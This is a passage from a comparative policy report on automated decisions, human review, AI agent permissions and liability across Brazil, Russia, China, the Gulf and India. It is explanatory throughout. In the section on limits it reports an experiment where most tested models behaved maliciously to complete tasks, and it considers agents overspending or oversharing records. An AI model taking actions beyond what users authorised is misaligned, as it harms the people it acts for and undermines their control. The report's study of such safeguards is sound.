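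Bill 2338 would restore human review. Under the version Senator Pacheco introduced, people could request human intervention in or review of any decision that had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. An operator could avoid this only by proving that human review was impossible, and would then have to provide an effective alternative. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the bill had drawn almost 200 amendments by the time the Senate passed it in December 2024. The Senate's version gives the right to people affected by high-risk systems and makes it depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Pacheco's text listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the Chamber of Deputies can still change the list, so it is unclear whether a final law would cover loans.

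The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that it was still drafting its text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the leaders had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

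A separate consumer bill could also restore human review. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved the bill in June. It includes audits for discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions.

### Russia: a right to a human that lasted three months

Russia has the strictest default rule of the six countries. Article 16 of its personal data law, *ФЗ 152* (Federal Law 152), forbids organisations from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that have legal consequences for a person or otherwise affect their rights and legitimate interests. Such decisions are allowed only if the person consents in writing, or if a federal law permits them and adds safeguards. *Data Protection in Russia*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists them among the few cases in which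 ordinary consent is not enough.

An organisation that uses an exception must explain how it makes the decision and what legal consequences may follow. It must also let the person object, and must answer the objection within thirty days. But the law does not require a human to consider the objection, and a lender can ask every applicant to sign a consent form.

On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft AI law that included a more direct right. Citizens could refuse AI and receive the service in a "human" format (Soloviova, 2026, *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*), but only in cases that the government had yet to specify. Maximenko and Polevaya (2026), in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России*, describe the other rights in the draft. People would be notified of autonomous decisions that affected their rights,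 and could claim compensation for harm from unlawful uses of AI. Before going to court, they could also appeal against AI-assisted decisions by public bodies and organisations with state participation.

It is less clear whether the draft included a right to human review. BGP's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), another law firm's guide, first lists rights to an explanation and to reconsideration with human participation. Later it lists only notice and a right of appeal, and describes the draft's protection against automated decisions as noticeably weaker than Article 16's. The later description is probably right, because neither of the other two summaries mentions human review.

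The final law left out the right to refuse AI. On 25 June 2026 the ministry removed the provisions on user rights from the bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the reduced bill on 8 July, and the official legal portal published the signed law on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a detailed summary of the adopted text, lists no right to refuse AI.

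Even if the Act had kept the right, it might not have helped a loan applicant. The Act covers only large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026). Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that specialised programs and traditional machine learning fall outside it. Ordinary credit-scoring software usually belongs to these excluded categories.

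BGP's guide suggests why businesses might have disliked the draft right. Most companies that had adopted AI had already cut their spending on in-person service and would have had to build a second, manual channel. Whether or not this persuaded the ministry, Article 16 is again the main protection.

### The Gulf and India

The federal data protection law of the United Arab Emirates, Decree-Law 45 of 2021, contains the clearest right to human review. Under Article 18, people may object to automated decisions that have legal consequences or seriously affect them, unless a contract, another law or their own earlier consent provides for automation. If they request it, the organisation must involve a person in reviewing the decision. However, organisations do not have to comply with the law until six months after the government issues its detailed regulations, and it had not issued them by mid-2025.

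Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone with its own data protection rules, prohibits some automated decisions by default, as Russia does. According to ADGM's *Data subject rights* (2025), companies must not make decisions with legal consequences for a person solely by automated means, and the individual "does not need to actively exercise this right". One of its examples of solely automated processing is a system that decides whether to award a loan. The zone's regulations allow exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but the person can then ask for human intervention.

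Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law has no general right to contest an automated decision. Its implementing regulations require an organisation to get explicit consent before it processes credit data or makes decisions based solely on automated processing. A Saudi customer can therefore refuse a solely automated decision by withholding consent, but has no right to a human reviewer after consenting.

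India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 grants no right to refuse an automated decision, to have it explained or to have a person review it. People can see and correct their data, and file a grievance. If an organisation is likely to use someone's data to make a decision that affects them, it must make sure the data is complete, accurate and consistent. The rules of November 2025 gave organisations 18 months to comply with most of the Act, including these provisions.

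### What the shop assistant can demand

The table shows her rights after the refusal, or before it where the law works through consent. It covers only binding rules.

| Country | Explanation | Refusing automation | Review by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Clarification from the lender | Yes, if software alone decides | Implied by the right to refuse |
| Brazil | Criteria and procedures, except trade secrets | No | Review, but a program may do it |
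| Russia | Procedure and legal consequences | Yes, by withholding written consent | Objection with an answer in 30 days, but no human required |
| UAE, federal law | Information about automated decisions | Objection, with broad exceptions | Yes, on request |
| Saudi Arabia | No specific right | Yes, by withholding explicit consent | No |
| India | Main reasons for the refusal, from a bank | No | No |

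The borrower has the strongest rights on paper in the Emirates, but the federal law excludes banking and credit data covered by separate legislation. Her lender would probably argue that the law doesn't apply to her credit file, and she would have to rely on the central bank's consumer rules. Her position would be stronger if the lender were based in the Abu Dhabi free zone.

India ranks last for rights over automated decisions, but an applicant refused a scooter loan because of an error in her credit file might get the loan sooner there than in Brazil. The Reserve Bank of India requires banks to give the main reasons for rejecting a loan in writing. If the letter mentioned an unpaid debt from 2023, she would know that something was wrong and could ask the credit bureau to correct her file, then apply again. In Brazil she could demand a review, but if a program does the review using the same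 file, it will refuse her again. She would have to find the error herself, perhaps from the criteria the lender discloses, and use her separate right to correct the data.

Article 16 entitles a Russian applicant to an explanation of the procedure, from which she may learn only that the lender scores credit histories. Russian consumer credit law generally lets lenders refuse without giving reasons. The Bank of Russia's *Code of Ethics for AI in Finance* (2025) goes further by recommending that lenders let clients deal with an employee and, on request, have an employee reconsider a decision. However, a lender may withhold explanations if it has reasonable grounds to think that they would make the AI less effective. The bank's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) describes the code as advisory, so a lender can refuse her request for an employee.

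Under the March draft, a bank customer's right to appeal before going to court would have depended on who owned the bank. The right covered organisations with state participation, such as Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, but not private lenders.

In China, a loan applicant whom an automated system has confused with another woman can refuse the purely automated decision, but she then depends on the employee who takes over to notice that the two women have different identity numbers. In Saudi Arabia, she could have withheld consent beforehand, though the lender might then have declined to consider her at all. Once the lender has refused her the loan, she can only ask for her data to be corrected.

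None of these laws lets her stop the software. She can sometimes withdraw consent to the use of her own data, but under Article 15 of the Chinese law this does not affect what the lender has already done, and the lender continues to use the system on everyone else. It makes more sense to give that power to someone who can see the whole system. Russia's March draft did this by requiring operators to suspend a system immediately if it threatened life, health, property, state security or the environment.

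### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A right to human review is useful only if the reviewer finds mistakes. People tend to accept a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Recent experiments show that experience and training do not remove it.

The study closest to the loan case is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's research centre. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a program designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either program, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance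 on when to override a recommendation.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training helps, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the planted errors probably had a larger effect on the cases that contained them. The study is small and used written cases rather than real patients, but it suggests that a training course may not be enough to prevent automation bias.

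Both experiments test something slightly different from a right to review. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (ICO), distinguishes human involvement while an organisation is making a decision from human intervention afterwards, at the affected person's request. The bankers and doctors were involved in the decision, and nobody had told them that a particular answer might be wrong. A reviewer who opens the shop assistant's complaint knows that she disputes the result and, if she has been able to explain the mix-up, where to look. This reviewer should do better than the participants did, although the experiments cannot show by how much.

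There is also evidence from real work that people can catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The researchers compared these with the scores the tool should have shown and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Besides the score, staff had the caller's account and the family's records.

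### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human review can therefore reply that it works under certain conditions, and that the failures mostly happen when those conditions are missing. In the shop assistant's case, information matters most. A reviewer who sees only "score 412, refuse" has no reason to disagree, while one who sees both credit files can spot the error in a minute. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result, which the British guidance treats as part of the meaning of human intervention. An employee who has to justify every reversal to a manager, but no confirmations, will soon learn to confirm the automated decision.

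Judging by the Pakistani doctors, training helps less than one might expect, but reviewers still need to know what information the software lacks. They also need time, and the expense of that time was Bolsonaro's main argument against human review. Suppose a lender refuses 40,000 applications a month and one applicant in twenty asks for a review. At half an hour each, the 2,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for about seven employees. A lender of that size can afford them. A start-up with six employees might struggle if it refused as many people, but the paragraph that Bolsonaro vetoed would have let the authority take a company's size into account. His objection was therefore stronger against the original 2018 wording than against the version he vetoed.

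The laws now in force set few of these conditions. The Emirati law requires a human element in the review but does not specify what the person must see or have the power to change. The Chinese law does not describe the person's role. Bill 2338 as introduced comes closer by requiring the people who supervise high-risk systems to understand a system's limits and be able to reverse its results. If the Chamber keeps both these requirements and the right to human review, it could apply the same requirements to whoever reads the shop assistant's complaint.

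## Which decisions a machine may take alone

A person can usually ask for a review only after software has made its decision. An AI agent acting on a person's behalf may delete files or send money before anyone thinks to ask for a review. People therefore need to decide beforehand which steps an agent may take without asking.

China has gone furthest towards specifying which decisions AI agents in general may take alone. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 items into English and adds a commentary.

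### China's three classes of decision

The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), uses the same definition. A chatbot that only answers questions probably falls outside this definition because it doesn't carry out any actions. But the definition sets no minimum level for these abilities, and a calendar program that notices a clash, moves one of the meetings and tells the other guests has all five to a small degree.

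Item 6 separates decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take by itself. Even for the last group, users keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority". Agents must stay within what the user has authorised.

However, item 6 doesn't assign any decisions to a class. It calls for somebody to "clearly define the boundaries and required permissions" without naming who, so the work could fall to officials, standards committees or the companies that make agents. The Opinions don't specify whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, submit government forms or approve loans, which are all questions raised in the Geopolitechs commentary.

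The meaning of "authorisation" is also unclear. Geopolitechs translates the middle class of decisions as those "requiring user authorization", which suggests that the agent must stop and ask. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes them as decisions that agents make "with user authorization", which could include permission given months earlier. An agent that buys groceries every week would have to ask 52 times a year under the first reading, but could ask just once under the second.

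The user's final say also has a practical limit, because users may learn of an agent's action only after it can no longer be undone. A user can move back a meeting that an agent has rescheduled, but can't restore a photograph once the agent has deleted the only copy. Item 2 calls for tools to detect, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour, but this is an aim for developers and gives users no right to have anything restored.

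Item 6 protects an agent's users, who are often not the people its decisions affect. If a bank used an agent to reject the shop assistant's application for a scooter loan, the bank would be the user. The bank would have the right to know and the final say, while she would still depend on Article 24 of the data protection law. This matters because item 21 encourages the use of agents in credit approval.

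Chinese courts provide the clearest example of a decision reserved for a person. In May 2026 a Shenzhen court and three research institutions published Meng and Liu's *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to using agents in judicial work. The guide treats agents as assistants and warns that core judicial powers could shift to them, leaving judges in charge in name only. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford also finds that official Chinese sources present AI in the courts as an aid to efficiency, not a replacement for judges' discretion.

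The ruling therefore belongs to the judge, but item 30 of the Opinions encourages agents that organise case materials, review evidence and generate legal documents. A judge who signs a draft from the same agent that sorted the evidence may have made the decision in little more than name. It is easy to reserve the final decision for a person, but how meaningful that decision is depends on how much the agent did beforehand.

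### Sensitive sectors and everyday uses

Item 11 also sorts agents by field. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide where companies may use agents. They can require companies to file products with the authorities, test them and recall faulty ones. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, the rules of online platforms and industry self-regulation.

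The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. Item 3 supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so those four are reasonable guesses, and finance is another.

An agent's field and the class of its decisions are separate. An entertainment app may still need its user's authorisation to spend money, while a hospital's agent may be free to order more bandages. Some actions in lower-risk fields are also dangerous. The Opinions give office work as an example of a lower-risk field, but an office agent with access to a company's customer database could delete it.

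Companies have started writing the industry rules that the Opinions encourage. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on agents and personal information, with the search company Baidu among the firms involved, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November a research institute under the industry ministry launched a broader convention with Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports 20 founding organisations and eight measures. The measures include security, user protection, common technical standards and faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce, but none determines what an agent may decide alone.

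A list of actions for each class is more likely to come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In a 90-page report described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the committee identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, including one for classifying agent applications by security. On 1 July the committee issued a guideline on assessing, deploying, operating and retiring agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Four weeks later it published a draft on the security of agents' interactions, with comments due by 12 August (USITO, 2026).

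The Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the government issued in September 2026, also puts more emphasis on agents than earlier versions did. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

### The mistaken date of 15 July

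The translated text of the Opinions gives no starting date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* lists only their adoption on 8 May. Some summaries say the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but that is when the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, separate rules on human-like AI, took effect. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* both confirm the date for the Measures.

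The mistake is understandable. The three agencies behind the Opinions are also among the five that issued the Measures, and Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups the two documents as developments of July 2026. Shortly before the Measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised human-like agents in their apps Doubao and Qwen. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported this under a headline about "disabling AI agents". DigiChina's *Lexicon* also found several Chinese terms for agents in use at the same time, which adds to the confusion.

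The Measures apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions, and exempt productivity assistants, according to AI Safety in China. They will therefore rarely cover an agent that books tickets or pays bills. The draft required a person to take over a conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

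Hogan Lovells concludes that the Opinions "do not have the force of law", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions". So a company cannot break item 6 in the way it can break Article 24 of the data protection law. Still, three powerful agencies have announced where they want regulation to go, and the companies they regulate will take notice.

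Under older rules, a company that offers an AI agent to customers in China generally has to file its algorithm and its generative AI service with the authorities, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Companies that break these rules can face fines of up to 100,000 yuan, shutdown orders and the loss of their business licence.

### Purposes in Dubai

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own data protection law, has had binding rules on autonomous systems since 1 September 2023. These rules, called Regulation 10, cover only the processing of personal data within the zone. They are among the first legislation in the Emirates to mention AI, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) traces their concepts to OECD guidelines and to British and European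 data protection law.

Regulation 10 divides decisions differently from the Chinese Opinions, focusing on who chooses the purpose for which a system uses personal data. An organisation must tell people which purposes humans have defined. If the system can define further purposes itself, the notice must also describe the principles and limits that humans have set for this. For high-risk commercial processing, the organisation must also meet audit and certification requirements and keep to purposes that humans have defined or approved. The condition on purposes also appears in *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

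Suppose an insurer in the zone uses an agent to handle claims. If the agent starts using the claims data to predict which customers are likely to leave, it has adopted a new purpose, and in high-risk processing a person would have to approve that purpose. Rejecting or paying a claim requires no new purpose, so Regulation 10 would not require a person to approve either step. Item 6 of the Opinions would require somebody to classify actions such as paying a claim.

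Enforcement came later than the rules. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance firm Waystone, said it was planned to start in early 2026. In August 2026, Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* reported that full enforcement had begun, with fines from 25,000 US dollars per violation and a duty to appoint an "Autonomous Systems Officer" for high-risk processing. Noqta is a minor outlet, so the fines are worth checking with the zone's authorities. The rules may change soon. A consultation on amending Regulation 10 and adding a Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification closed on 18 July 2026, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*.

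### The other governments

Outside the free zones, Gulf guidance has no equivalent of the three classes. SDAIA's 2023 Principles and MOCAI's guide both apply to agents, but neither separates the steps an agent may take alone from those that need permission.

Meanwhile, Emirati governments are deploying agents. Under its digital strategy of January 2025, Abu Dhabi aims to automate all government processes by 2027. In October 2025 the emirate launched AutoGov, a feature of its TAMM services app that handles routine tasks such as licence renewals and bill payments. Such a service can save time only if residents give permission once and leave later steps to the software, so it relies on the looser meaning of authorisation.

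India has discussed agents more than it has regulated them. The FREE-AI report on AI in finance, from which the drafting committee took its seven sutras, was published in August 2025. It recommends strong governance before banks deploy systems that can make financial decisions independently, including human oversight, especially for medium-risk and high-risk uses. These are a committee's recommendations to the Reserve Bank and the firms it regulates. They would let a low-risk agent, such as one that moves spare cash into a savings account, act fairly freely.

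At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, business and policy panels discussed the shift from software that supports decisions to agents that carry out tasks. Digital India's official account, *Trust, Safety and Governance Take Centre Stage at Agentic AI Roundtable*, mentions accountability, cybersecurity and public trust but no agreed rule. The government's e-governance division (NeGD) published the same account with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect official policy.

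Russia's code forbids AI Actors to delegate moral choices to a machine but doesn't list which choices are moral, so it leaves unclear whether an AI agent may make most of its everyday decisions alone. Brazil's bill, as Senator Pacheco introduced it, lists high-risk uses by field rather than by individual step. These include critical infrastructure, recruitment, credit scoring, self-driving vehicles that could injure people, and health applications that help with diagnosis. A machine may still make decisions in these fields, but the bill requires human supervision.

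### An agent books a clinic

Suppose a retired bus driver in Chengdu with a painful knee tells the agent on his phone to find a specialist this week, spend no more than 300 yuan and handle the paperwork. The table applies item 6 to each step. The Opinions contain no such assignments, so these are only a plausible reading.

| Step | Likely class | Where an honest reader could disagree |
|---|---|---|
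| Search for clinics and compare appointments | Left to the agent | A search that misses the best hospital has already narrowed his choice |
| Choose a doctor and reserve a time | Left to the agent, if cancelling is free | Choosing a doctor is a medical decision that many patients would want to make |
| Enter his symptoms and medicines on a form | Needs authorisation | He has already told the agent to deal with the paperwork |
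| Send the clinic his medical records | Needs authorisation | The decision may be his alone, because the law requires his consent |
| Pay a deposit of 200 yuan | Needs authorisation | His limit of 300 yuan may already be the authorisation |
| Agree to an injection in the knee | Reserved to the user | He may have agreed to the same treatment twice before |

The records are the hardest case. China's data protection law treats health information as sensitive and requires separate consent for its use. If the clinic's website asks for that consent and the agent ticks the box, it is unclear whether the driver has consented. Arguably he has, because he chose the agent to act for him, much as he might send his daughter with the papers. But one could also argue that the law is meant to make him think about this particular disclosure, and he never did.

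The agent could also send too many records. The clinic needs the X-rays of the driver's knee, but his file may include treatment for depression, and sending the whole file is simpler than selecting from it. Reed Smith points out that agents that work by taking screenshots can capture information that never appears in their output. The driver's records could therefore also reach the company that runs the agent.

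The payment is ambiguous even though the driver set a limit of 300 yuan. If the agent pays the 200-yuan deposit and the clinic later charges another 250 for the consultation, each payment is under the limit but the total is 450. The driver probably meant the limit to cover the whole visit, but the agent could apply it to each payment. Both readings are plausible, and item 6 doesn't establish which one applies.

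It is also unclear which field the agent belongs to. Its maker would describe it as a consumer app, and item 22 of the Opinions lists online shopping and bill payment among ordinary uses of phones and other devices. A health official might compare it to the consultation agents that hospitals should develop "gradually" under item 26. If the agent only finds a free appointment, the maker has the better argument. If it asks where the knee hurts and uses the answer to choose a type of specialist, it is doing some of a clinic's work, so filing and testing would make sense.

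Under Dubai's approach, an agent from a company in the free zone could probably take all the steps up to the payment by itself, if people had defined arranging an appointment as one of its purposes. The company would have to give the driver a clear notice, and might need certification because the agent handles health data. In Brazil, the same agent would probably count as high-risk only if it helped with the diagnosis.

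### Limits instead of constant approval

Under the table's assignments, the driver has to answer four requests, and he could have phoned the clinic in that time. Critics of strict approval rules can fairly object that an agent that keeps asking for permission does little more than a booking website. The requests may also fail to protect him, because he may approve the injection without reading about it, like the clerk with four hundred payments.

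The usual approach is to set limits in advance and reserve human approval for the steps that matter most. Singapore's framework for agents, which Hogan Lovells compares with the Chinese Opinions, does this. Organisations first assess how much an agent can do and whether its actions are reversible, then restrict the tools, systems and data it can reach. They keep effective human oversight, especially for high-stakes or irreversible decisions. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) also says that organisations must define the conditions under which an agent may act and enforce them as their systems change.

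Banks in India have used a simple version of this for years. A customer approves a recurring payment once, and the bank can then usually collect up to 15,000 rupees at a time without asking again. It must send the customer a message a day in advance, so the customer still has time to refuse. Larger sums generally need fresh approval.

Limits work only if something enforces them, and the agent itself may not be reliable enough to do so. AI Safety in China describes an experiment by researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, who put ten leading models in situations where they could complete a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten had a rate of misaligned behaviour above 65 per cent. Because the researchers built these dilemmas deliberately, the figure can't be used to estimate how often a booking agent would overspend, but it is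 a good reason to enforce the limit outside the agent. If the driver's bank blocks any payment that takes the total above 300 yuan, he doesn't have to rely on the agent to obey a limit written in his instructions.

The same applies to data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. An agent with the password to the driver's full medical file can send all of it, even if the driver wanted to share only the X-rays. The driver would be safer giving the agent a folder that contains only those.

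This solution fits the Opinions only if "authorisation" includes permission given in advance. If the user must approve every decision in the middle class separately, limits can make the agent safer but cannot reduce the number of requests. Advance permission probably counts, since the Opinions promote agents for shopping and bill payment, where constant requests would discourage users. The driver could then set a cap at his bank, prepare the folder of X-rays and approve the contents of the form beforehand. The agent would need to ask him only about the injection.

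## Who answers for harm done by an autonomous system

An AI agent can stay within every limit its user has set and still cause harm that nobody intended. Its developer may have tested it carefully, the company running it may have followed the instructions, and the user may have asked for something harmless. Each then has some grounds to deny fault. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

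His argument starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes control to the user by providing instructions that describe what the product will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

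A machine that keeps learning after it is sold makes responsibility harder to assign, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can still predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents did nothing more than switch it on. Since such a machine learns by trial and error, mistakes are a normal part of how it works and don't necessarily mean it is defective. Matthias concluded that society must either do without these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

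Matthias's argument is stronger about blame than about compensation. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law has long made people pay for harm they could not have prevented. If the manufacturer has to pay whenever its robot hurts someone, the child's family gets compensation without proving that anybody did wrong. The manufacturer had also already chosen to sell families with children a robot that can change its own gait. Matthias similarly grants in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift may be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

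AI agents make the problem more common. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, compares them with chatbots. A user who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it, so the chain of causes is short. An agent that sends messages by itself, using what it stored in earlier sessions, creates a long chain that the user and the developer may both be unable to follow.

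### Somebody must answer, but who?

Clause 3.2 of Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* forbids AI Actors to transfer "rights of responsible moral choice" to a system, or to delegate responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. A person or legal entity must always answer for those consequences. But the clause only encourages AI Actors, rather than requiring them, to determine the responsibilities of each participant.

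The ban on transferring moral choices is easy to follow in a hospital with one free ventilator and two patients, where software can rank the patients and a doctor can decide. It is harder to follow when a driverless vehicle has half a second either to brake sharply in front of a lorry or to swerve towards a cyclist, because nobody can decide in that time. In that case, the ban can only mean that engineers must make such choices beforehand, in the rules they give the vehicle.

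Clause 2.2 is more useful for dividing responsibility. It ties each AI Actor's responsibility to the damage, the actor's role in the system's life cycle and its "possible and real impact" on causing the damage. By that test, the robot pet's manufacturer would bear more responsibility than the parents. However, the clause does not set each actor's share or provide a way to calculate it.

China's Norms tell everyone involved to "insist that humans are the ultimately responsible entities", in CSET's translation. The Chinese word is again *renlei*, humankind, so the clause doesn't identify a person or company that could be sued. The Norms also call for clear responsibilities and for accountability at every stage of a system's life. Under Articles 15 and 17 of the Chinese text, which are more practical, suppliers should prevent injuries and losses from design and product defects and plan how to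 compensate for losses, but the Norms don't specify who would be paid or how much. The committee's earlier *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) put the same idea under the heading "Shared Responsibility" in the official English version.

Chinese rules on the ethical review of AI projects address the separate difficulty of tracing what happened. As Xinmin Evening News quoted them in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), reviewers should check whether an organisation keeps logs that allow it to find the stage where something went wrong and identify the person responsible. An investigator could use such a log to establish when the robot pet began to gallop, but not whether the manufacturer should have foreseen it.

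India's committee recommends graded liability in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Responsibility would depend on a company's function, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. A developer that sold diagnostic software without testing it on Indian patients would therefore answer for more than a clinic that followed the instructions. This is a proposal for future rules, so existing law applies for now, and the committee finds it unclear in places. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects intermediaries, such as search engines, from liability for other people's content if they don't select or modify it. The committee thinks this immunity would not cover many systems that generate content.

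Two other passages in the Guidelines favour companies. The committee notes a recommendation from the report on AI in finance that regulators be "tolerant" of first or one-off errors, although it adds that the rule of law is paramount. It also wants regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, to offer "reasonable legal immunities", but does not say whether these would stop an injured person from claiming compensation.

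In the Gulf, the Dubai guidelines and MOCAI's guide divide accountability for a system's outcomes among the people who design, develop and deploy it. The Saudi Principles list more parties, including designers, vendors, buyers, developers, owners and assessors. None of the three documents specifies how these parties should split compensation, and because all three are guidance, an injured person has to rely on ordinary civil law.

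The principle that a human is always responsible rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't establish who should answer for the harm. Suppose an AI booking agent in Chengdu sends a retired bus driver's whole medical file to a knee clinic, including his treatment for depression. A court could hold the agent's maker responsible, or the clinic for requesting too much, or the driver himself for ticking "share records". Each ruling would be consistent with the principle, but the choice would matter a great deal to the driver.

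### Rules that decide who pays

Of the Brazilian texts, Bill 2338 goes furthest in turning responsibility into civil liability. Senator Pacheco's version required suppliers and operators to compensate for any damage their systems caused, whatever the degree of autonomy. For high-risk systems, they would be strictly liable in proportion to their part in the damage, so the victim would not have to prove fault. For other systems, the law would presume the supplier or operator was at fault unless they proved otherwise.

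The Senate dropped this scheme before passing the bill. Under the Senate's version, Brazil's consumer code continues to govern harm to consumers, and the Civil Code and special laws govern other harm. A court decides which regime applies by considering the system's autonomy, its degree of risk and the kind of company involved. Judges must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Companies testing AI in a sandbox stay liable for harm to others, a point the Indian committee left open.

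Pacheco's rule would have been easier to apply, because a victim could look up whether a use was high-risk and know what to prove. The Senate's rule avoids a clash with existing codes that impose strict liability in many cases, but it gives the parties more to argue about. By 1 October 2026, the Chamber of Deputies had not adopted its own text to replace the Senate's.

Russia, by contrast, took the liability provisions out of its AI law. According to Denuo, the president's council on civil legislation objected that parts of the original draft contradicted the Civil Code, and the version the State Duma adopted in July 2026 no longer covered liability. The www1.ru report *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* adds that the drafters left responsibility for the results of neural networks to later subordinate acts. These acts can do little, because government decrees may not contradict the Civil Code. They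 could require insurance, for example, but could not take away a victim's claim under the Code.

Russia lets companies test AI in experimental legal regimes, where the government relaxes certain rules for a trial. Under a 2024 amendment to the law on these regimes, participants must insure their liability for harm to people's lives, health and property, including harm from AI. If an AI system causes harm, a commission investigates the circumstances. The insurance requirement is a sensible answer to Matthias, because it provides money before anyone has settled who was at fault, but it applies only to the trials.

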